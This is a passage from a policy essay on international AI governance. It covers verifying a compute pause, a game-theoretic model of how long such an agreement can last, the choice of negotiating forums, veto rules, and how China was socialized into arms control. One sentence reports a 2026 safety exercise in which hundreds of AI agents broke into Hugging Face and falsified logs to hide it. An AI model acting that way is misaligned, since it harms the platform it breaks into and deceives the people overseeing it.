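Even on the slowest estimate, such a run would fit into a site below the satellite limit after about a year, and on the fastest it would need only a single server after two years. The fastest estimate may never have applied to the most capable models, and progress would probably slow if laboratories stopped testing ideas in large training runs. But on either estimate, a threshold set in 2026 would not mean the same thing in 2028. It would have to fall over time, which means more sites to monitor and more chances to hide one.

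Barnett concludes that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, which is harder to check than training. According to Scher, Barnett found in an earlier study that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips. There are also few researchers to monitor, and tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. Scher's 28 candidate mechanisms include interviews with researchers, full-time auditors inside AI companies, and automated review of the companies' code. He notes that these measures would be less useful if AI systems came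 to do most of the research, because software is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

Discovering a breach late is especially serious with AI because inspectors cannot reverse it. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy their missiles in front of each other, but a state that admitted training a forbidden model could never prove that it had deleted every copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few, and the files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

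### The response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a pause between two rivals to examine how early a breach must be caught. It assumes that a leader and a follower six months behind both stop work on more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarted, it would advance partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader had already done. Because there is less to learn as the gap closes, the follower would need more than six months to catch up with the paused leader. Gan sets the time at 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

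The response window is the time the other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before it loses its position. If the leader could restart at once, the window equals the follower's catch-up time. Gan's main point is that the window shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep buying chips, and in the example their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later starts from the same level of ability but with more chips, so it catches up sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither side has broken any rule in that time.

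Whether the agreement can survive depends on how much monitoring the two countries need and how much they are willing to buy. For each country, the amount has to satisfy

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η.

- **m** is the intensity of monitoring: the average number of times a month that it would expose a country that was cheating.
- **w** is the response window in months.
- **C** is the country's payoff if both pause.
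- **R** is its payoff if both race. The repeated game called this P and used R for mutual restraint.
- **η** (eta) is what each unit of monitoring costs the country.
- **ξ** (xi) measures the temptation to cheat. It equals ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], where T is the payoff from cheating when the other side finds out too late.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). If the other side discovers it in time, they both race and it gets R, and otherwise it gets T. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

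C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T,

which rearranges to mw ≥ ξ. The right side is the most that the country would pay. The agreement is worth C − R to it, and if monitoring costs more than that, it would rather race.

In Gan's example, both countries have C = 2.5, R = 1, T = 3.2 and η = 27. The temptation ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Neither country will support more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is therefore possible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months.

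| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Below the limit of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the agreement was worth. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. On these numbers, it would last less than a third that long.

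The example requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the threshold, a country that cheats has only a 32% chance of being caught within the window, which is enough to deter cheating because a country gains only moderately more by cheating than by pausing. Governments that feared a catastrophe might not be satisfied with that, since a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 50% at the start of the pause would take slightly more monitoring than either country in the example is willing to pay for.

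The main difficulty is probably finding hidden sites. In tests on a site with a tamper-proof power meter, Kimpson and colleagues' program caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. A government that meant to cheat would avoid such sites. Inspectors would then need about a 32% chance of finding a hidden site, first within 12 months and later within seven months. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their methods.

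### What moves the date

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and changing them moves the date a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
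| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Cheaper monitoring lets the countries afford more of it, so they can manage with a window of only 3.45 months. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, but the agreement in effect ends at month 31.8, because from then on the planned restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. Research on the instruments described above could therefore lengthen an agreement, even if it never made detection certain.

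In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires it to do the same safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this too, the estimated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. When Gan cuts the risk in the game by the same proportion, pausing becomes more attractive, cheating becomes less attractive, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window drops to 5.44 months, and the follower's catch-up time reaches that length in month 25.5.

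A slow response to a breach uses up the available time just as slow detection does. If the leader needs two months to bring back its staff and restart training, it loses eight months of agreement. A government would also need time to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The United States took six years to settle its complaint about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Gan's result depends entirely on the growth of compute, which Gan assumes no agreement affects. But two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. If the two countries bought fewer new chips during the pause, a late cheat would have a smaller advantage over an early one, and the window would shrink more slowly. Controls on chip factories could therefore make an agreement last longer, as well as keep chips out of hidden sites.

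Gan's follower is also weaker than China. It does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and it gets 81% of its early progress from the leader. China has about a seventh of the American share of compute on Epoch AI's newest figures. Research capacity in the model rises with the square root of compute, so China would have about 38% of American capacity if its companies used their chips as well as American ones do. Gan finds that an agreement remains possible until month 8 if the follower has 27% of the leader's research capacity, and until month 2.5 if it has 42%. At 38%, the two countries could agree to a pause only until some point between those months, far earlier than month 18.9.

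The payoffs are even less well supported. Gan says that no evidence guides the values that the two countries place on survival and on strategic control, and the date depends heavily on them. The model also treats it as decisive if the follower overtakes a paused leader, even briefly. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If governments cared only about who got there first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a cheating leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date can move forward to month 12.4.

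The model makes agreement look easier than it would be because it leaves out false alarms by inspectors and includes only the financial cost of monitoring, not the harm from exposing secrets.

The threat to restart must also be believable, which depends on how dangerous the leader thinks a race would be. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower cheat than race too, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement is then possible only until month 10.4. The governments most afraid of a race would therefore have the strongest reason to want a pause but would be least able to enforce it by threatening to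 resume. They would need other penalties, such as cutting off chips or trade, which Gan's model does not include.

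## Choosing the forum and its members

A threat to cut off a rule-breaking state's chips or trade works only if the states that supply it or trade with it agree to carry it out. Who negotiates an AI rule therefore also affects how enforceable it is. The United States and China could bargain alone, a club of capable or like-minded states could write rules for its members, or all 193 members of the United Nations could negotiate together.

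### Two governments, a club or everyone

Small groups can agree quickly. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Two governments can also accept more demanding terms, as when the United States and the Soviet Union later let each other post permanent inspectors outside a missile factory. But small groups can't bind other states. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

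A club is better suited to setting common standards. If its members tested AI models the same way, a developer could test a model once and sell it in every member state, and outside companies that wanted to sell there would have a reason to follow the same standards.

A universal body has more legitimacy, meaning that states accept its rules as rightful even when those rules disadvantage them. But agreement is slower, because governments have different priorities. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the UN's AI meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. A single state can also hold up a body that works by consensus, as Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

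Negotiators can combine these approaches. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation committee in Geneva, with the article on inspection left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The two rivals did most of the drafting, but to win other states' consent they had to accept changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968.

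### What happens when a club leaves out the rival

A powerful state outside a club can accept rules that others wrote, ignore them, or start a body of its own. The last choice makes the first club harder to fill. In the simplified trade model used earlier for the Montreal Protocol, each existing member added 0.2 to the gain from joining, and membership cost 6 after aid, so joining paid once the club had more than 30 members. Suppose a rival founds a second club that demands nothing, and each club stops trading with the other's members. Joining the first now means losing trade with the second, so it pays only if

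0.2 × (k₁ − k₂) > 6,

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of members in the first and second clubs. The stricter club must be ahead by more than 30 members. Against a rival club of 20, it needs more than 50 members instead of more than 30. No AI club yet cuts off trade in this way, so the numbers only illustrate why a lax competitor matters.

After India's nuclear test of 1974, the Soviet Union helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports. Both superpowers were therefore bound by the same lists of restricted goods. By contrast, the seven largest Western economies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 without China. The United States penalised Chinese companies in the early 1990s for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. China promised to follow the regime's guidelines and later applied to join, but the members have not admitted it. Excluded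 states don't always build a rival regime, and China did not, but an important supplier remains outside the group.

The evidence from AI is ambiguous. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and that December the United States launched Pax Silica, a grouping to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither country belongs to the other's body, but the dates don't show that either provoked the other, and China had its own reasons to want influence over AI rules. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report were more worried that the two bodies together could deepen the division of AI governance into American and Chinese camps.

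### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. White House and State Department officials who worked on technology led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. With no shared agenda and an American election six months away, neither government had much reason to continue. The two presidents made the November 2024 affirmation about nuclear weapons at their own meeting.

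The 2026 dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel at those meetings. Trade officials meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks on AI safety. Separately, the two militaries will conclude their own memorandum on crisis communication, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). An accident with a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know in advance which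 one to use.

They would also need to know what counts as an incident. The White House announcement did not define the term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. That incident would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

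American officials have also limited how far the dialogue can go. Kratsios wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The governments had promised another exchange in November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

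Few results are known. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China announced that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The only specific result, the understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, is known only from Bessent's statement. Press reports describe the leaders' meeting rather than a separate session of the dialogue, and mention no exchange of testing methods.

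Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested a lower standard for November, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Outsiders cannot verify whether the leaders had such a conversation.

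### The clubs

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes are government bodies that test AI models, and they use the network to run joint tests and make their results comparable. The network has no authority over companies or states. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2025 China presented an association of its own universities and research institutes as its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The network would be one of the easier groups for China to join, because engineers can compare test methods without revealing much about their models.

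Both states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six states and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list is the more official. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

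The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a common format and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. They agreed only to strengthen existing arrangements for warning each other of serious incidents and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The shutdown promise would still be useful if the companies kept it, because outsiders know little about what developers do with a model before releasing it.

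WAICO has a more solid legal form, since its 29 founders signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purposes as cooperation and global governance that make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no power to inspect members or limit what they do. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African and 12 Asian founders, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" and said that few African states and no Western governments had joined. They were right about Western governments, but the claim about African states looks wrong if Stan's count is correct,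 since more than a third of the founders are African.

Pax Silica, which is also nonbinding, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several of the same participants asked what it offered without a public plan. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted to know whether they would keep their access to American models. Governments in both groups seem more interested in getting technology than in agreeing on rules.

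### The United Nations

The UN has divided its work on AI between a panel that assesses evidence and a dialogue among governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 made no policy recommendations, because the chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

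Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to go beyond talks. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Participants at the Barbados summit put more weight on access. They proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, and also supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*,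 2026).

The timetable is probably unrealistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline, and the dialogue meets only once before then. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific matters. One of them thought the UN could best help by coordinating existing institutions.

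| Forum | Members | Powers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Two governments | None | Attended | Attended |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | None; alert rules undefined | Member | Member |
| Safety-institute network, November 2024 | Ten founders, including the EU | Joint tests | Founder | Outside |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 24 signatories | Nonbinding, some funding | Leader | Outside |
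| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 founders | None reported over members | Outside | Host |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Voluntary promises | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 193 states | Discussion | Sent an adviser | Member |
| UN scientific panel, first report July 2026 | 40 individual experts | Reports, without recommendations | No state seats | No state seats |

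Of these forums, only the bilateral talks and the UN dialogue include both governments, and neither can require anything of them.

### Who could block a decision

Proposals for a stronger body often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as their model. The leaders of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might need a similar agency, and Guterres spoke favourably of the idea the following month. The IAEA's inspectors mainly visit states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the sites they choose. An AI agency with the same arrangement would exempt the two states with the most powerful models from mandatory inspection.

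MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that takes the opposite approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition and accept its limits themselves. An executive council would direct the coalition, and a technical body would carry out verification. Both governments would want a veto in any such council, since neither would let the other assemble a majority against it. How much damage a veto does depends on what it can block, which varies widely among existing bodies.

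| Body | Decision | Votes needed | Can one accused state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council (15 members) | Impose sanctions | Nine, with no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| IAEA board (35) | Report a state for breaking its inspection agreement | Simple majority | No |
| Nuclear test ban council (51), not yet in force | Approve an on-site inspection | 30 | No |
| Chemical weapons council (41) | Stop an inspection that a member has demanded | Three-quarters | No |

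The chemical weapons rule suits AI best, because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects within 12 hours. A suspected state would struggle to win enough votes to delay inspectors until a training run had finished. A veto on penalties is harder to avoid. The IAEA's board voted by 27 to 3 in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, but only the Council could impose sanctions, and its permanent members can protect themselves and their allies. Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. If the United States or China could veto inspections as well as penalties, the council would learn about a breach only when the accused government allowed it to.

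Changes to the limits need a different rule. A compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, so a state that liked the old threshold could weaken the agreement by blocking a new one. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its existing controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries, and the change then binds everyone. This protects large groups without giving any one state a veto. But only two states have frontier programmes, so a majority of them would have to include both, and each would have a veto again. It would be safer to write a schedule of falling thresholds into the agreement and require a vote to interrupt it. Both governments would then have to accept several years of limits in advance, and they would probably bargain hard over the schedule.

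### States that host chips, factories and data centres

Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would leave gaps. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of AI compute since 2022 ended up outside both countries, more than China's share. The hypothetical rule on declaring training runs covers runs that American and Chinese companies carry out abroad, but it would not bind a Malaysian company using the same data centre in Malaysia. Inspectors would also need Malaysia's consent to enter the building.

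The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how two parties can arrange inspections in other countries. The United States had stationed missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium and had prepared a base in the Netherlands, so it signed a separate agreement with those five governments to let Soviet inspectors in. The hosts didn't need a vote on the treaty itself. Countries that host AI chips would have more bargaining power, because the chips belong to companies, bring investment and serve local customers.

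Washington now controls some of these sites through export licences. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries that need licences for advanced chips under the November rule, which exempts companies with American headquarters. Indonesia and Brazil are also founding members of WAICO, and Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Governments like these have little reason to choose a side, and an agreement that offered them chips in return for monitoring might appeal to them more than either group does now. Without such an agreement, a data centre operator subject to both American rules and a Chinese-led body would face two sets of questions about the same customers.

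States that make AI equipment matter as much as those that house it. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has signed the Paris Call and joined Pax Silica. South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is the hardest case, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and Taiwan has no seat at the UN. Pax Silica's members worked around this by having Taiwan endorse their principles in a separate statement. The IAEA is a better precedent for inspection. Its members stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971, but its inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors follow chips from TSMC's factories without asking Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a party.

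### Signs of a wrong choice

One sign that governments have chosen forums badly is that several forums are doing the same work. In about six weeks of summer 2026, leaders, ministers and officials discussed AI at the G7 in France, at three UN gatherings in Geneva and at China's conference in Shanghai. Some overlap is harmless, because a workshop on testing and a meeting of presidents serve different purposes. Duplication causes problems when bodies define the same thing differently. If WAICO, the safety institutes and the US–China channel each adopted their own definition of a serious incident, a company might have to report an accident to one and not to another, and nobody could compare the totals. Officials in New York and California have already had to coordinate their definitions of AI incidents to avoid this problem within one country.

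The rank of delegates is a more telling sign, but only when compared across forums. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to speak at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, while its Treasury Secretary negotiated with China and joined the discussions in Paris. Washington therefore takes some AI questions seriously enough to send a cabinet member, and its low-level delegation in Geneva reflects its opinion of the UN as a forum. China's foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement, and Xi spoke at the conference that followed. If a government sends junior officials to every forum, moving the talks will not help, because it does not want the rule.

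A text without obligations is the most common sign and the hardest to interpret. The negotiators may have chosen a forum too large to agree on anything firm, or they may be testing one another before a harder bargain. The next text should show which. If the US–China channel gets an incident threshold, named staff and a first exchange of reports in 2027, the vague announcement of September 2026 will look like a reasonable start. If the governments only announce the dialogue again at their next summit, then probably either the trade talks were the wrong forum for it or one or both governments never wanted more than an announcement.

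## Changing a government's position through membership

A government that joins a dialogue only for the announcement may want more from it later. Political scientists call it socialization when taking part in a group changes what a state does or wants without anyone paying or threatening it. The fullest evidence that this can happen to a great power is China's arms control record from 1980 to 2000.

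### How a norm spreads from state to state

Norms usually start with a few determined people. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross, which pressed governments to treat army medics as neutral. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, call such people norm entrepreneurs. They call the first stage emergence, when campaigners win governments over one at a time. If enough governments agree, a cascade follows. Other states adopt the norm quickly, often with no campaign at home, because their leaders want to gain foreign approval, belong or think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalization, governments follow the norm without discussing it. For example, hardly anyone now argues about whether medics should have immunity in war.

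Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in 20 states, about a third of the total at the time. Another 48 followed within 20 years, but some were former colonies writing their first constitutions, so the figure exaggerates how many existing governments changed their minds. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states, also roughly a third, supported a ban, and 124 accepted the Ottawa treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that this kind of rapid spread, which they call a cascade, rarely begins before a third of states have adopted a norm, though they admit that nobody has explained why or can predict when one will happen.

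It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, or if other states look up to it. Britain and France made landmines, so their support for the 1997 treaty banning them counted for more than that of a country that had none. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. The treaty spread even though the United States refused to sign it.

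No declaration limiting frontier AI with real obligations has come near the support of a third of the UN's members, or about 64 states. Wide membership would also help less than it did with landmines, because almost nothing would change if 190 states accepted a cap on frontier training and the United States and China did not. The subject is also hard to campaign on. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they are clear and protect innocent people from bodily harm, with few steps between cause and victim. Many steps separate a large training run in a data centre from anyone's injury, whereas the rule that a human decides whether to launch a weapon needs no explanation.

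### Three processes inside an institution

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm spreads among states, but not how attending the same meetings for ten years affects a delegation. Johnston (2007) tried to find out in *Social States*. He divided socialization into mimicking, social influence and persuasion, which leave different evidence.

| Process | Why the state changes | Evidence that would reveal it | If the other members stopped watching |
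|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | A newcomer unsure of the rules copies the others | Offices, procedures and vocabulary that match other members' and arrive before anyone has weighed their value | Routines continue, because careers now depend on them |
| Social influence | Leaders want status and dislike disgrace | Concessions that follow isolation, while officials at home argue about the country's image and still dislike the rule | The state drifts back |
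| Persuasion | Officials come to believe something new about cause and effect, or right and wrong | The same new arguments in private and at home, and restraint where nobody could check | The new conduct lasts |

Persuasion is the hardest to prove, because a diplomat can repeat an argument without believing it. Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, looked for it in two expert committees of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. He interviewed members in five rounds over five years and compared their answers with confidential summaries of the meetings. He asked whether their own views had changed, and which of coercion, bargaining, persuasion or imitation best described the discussions.

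The committee on national minorities began work during the Bosnian war. Positions hardened early, and its members traded concessions for five years without changing one another's minds. The committee on nationality dealt with what was then a dull technical subject. In a small working group, members exchanged views freely, and at least two seemed to rethink what nationality meant. Checkel concludes that persuasion works best in small, private, non-political groups, when the speaker has the group's respect and the listener is new to the subject. In Ukraine in the early 1990s, Western experts influenced the official in charge of citizenship, a former scholar of constitutional law and local government who had few settled opinions about citizenship. Hardly anyone in Ukraine had experience with decisions about citizenship, because Moscow had previously made them.

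Social influence depends on an audience's praise and blame, and a larger audience can give more of both. Johnston pointed out in an earlier article that socialization therefore challenges the usual assumptions about group size. Other scholars argue that public statements can also lead to persuasion, because politicians who keep repeating a principle eventually come to accept it. Checkel doubts this because nobody has shown how an insincere speaker becomes sincere. If he is right, officials should discuss the substance of an AI rule in a small group before announcing the result to a large audience.

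### China in four institutions

Johnston chose China because it looked like a difficult case. It was new to international institutions, its leaders believed firmly in power politics, and it was a potential rival of the United States. He carried out more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and their foreign counterparts. China had denounced much of arms control for decades, but by 2000 it took part about as much as the other major nuclear powers.

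The change in China's position began with mimicking other delegations. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) French review of the book *Social States*, the Foreign Ministry then built up a group of arms control specialists who wrote working papers in the style of other delegations and replaced denunciations with technical argument. As negotiations became faster and more complicated, these specialists took the lead in coordinating policy, often against the army and the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1997 the ministry gave arms control its own department. By then, many officials had an interest in China's continued participation.

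Social influence best explains China's decision to give up nuclear tests. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran from January 1994 to August 1996. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call China's signature its first multilateral agreement to limit its own weapons under verifiable conditions. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so Chinese designers still needed testing to modernise their weapons, and they said so when giving it up.

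International criticism increased throughout the negotiations. Protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near the test site. After France finished its last series of nuclear tests in January 1996, China was the only state still testing. It carried out a final test that July and announced a moratorium, which it described partly as a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. These included developing countries, whose good opinion China valued and whose cause it had claimed to lead for decades.

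In the same year, China made a smaller sacrifice under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting new manufacturing standards to make landmines less dangerous to civilians, although its army earned money by selling mines. Chinese diplomats sought compromises that would spare the country from condemnation. Yet China refused to sign the Ottawa landmine ban the following year and resisted criticism of its human rights record. Johnston discusses both as counter-examples. Ambrosetti adds that campaigners had negotiated the Ottawa treaty outside the usual forums, so Beijing didn't regard the treaty's supporters as a group whose approval it needed. A state gives much less weight to disapproval from outsiders than from a body it has chosen to join.

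Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, in which Southeast Asian states discuss security with the larger powers. The forum could not punish anyone, and its founders held that countries become safer by reassuring one another. Johnston found that Chinese participants came to accept much of this view. Acharya, in *Asian Regional Institutions*, sees a similar effect on India and Vietnam. In August 1995 the forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and China issued its first paper on arms control three months later. A fuller paper on national defence followed in July 1998, timed for the forum's meeting that year. Soldiers led the drafting, but Gill and Medeiros found little in it that China had not already published. Both papers could equally be examples of mimicking rather than persuasion.

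### Other explanations for the test ban

To show that socialization caused these decisions, Johnston had to rule out threats, payments and gains in power. His strongest case is the test ban, which froze China's nuclear technology behind that of the United States, so a simple wish for power does not explain China's decision. *Coercive Engagement* rejects Johnston's explanation but agrees that Washington used neither material threats nor side payments.

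Japan did, however, suspend grants to China after the test of May 1995, and it froze them for the rest of the year after another test. According to Gill and Medeiros, some analysts thought that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Japan also considered stopping its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding, but did not do so. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion. The timing fits a material explanation, but China went on testing for more than a year after the first suspension. The threat to the loans may have added to the pressure in 1996, and Johnston's evidence doesn't rule that out.

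*Coercive Engagement* argues that the United States and its allies trapped Chinese leaders in their own public promises, a process it calls rhetorical coercion. It refers to the language of "peaceful rise", which Chinese leaders adopted only around 2003, but they had made public promises before then. In October 1993, on the day of one of its own nuclear tests, China promised to help conclude the test ban treaty by 1996, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Social influence and rhetorical coercion both require an audience but not a change of belief. The cases can't easily separate them, because China had demanded nuclear disarmament for decades but had not campaigned comparably against mines, so both explanations predict that it would sign the test ban and refuse the mine ban.

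Ambrosetti mainly objects that Johnston separates reputation too sharply from material interest. An official with a good international reputation can win a larger budget and more influence at home, and powerful states help to decide whom the world condemns. He also thinks Johnston fails to rule out a simpler explanation, that China used the ASEAN forum to resist American pressure. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that Johnston studied only how China changed, not how the other members did.

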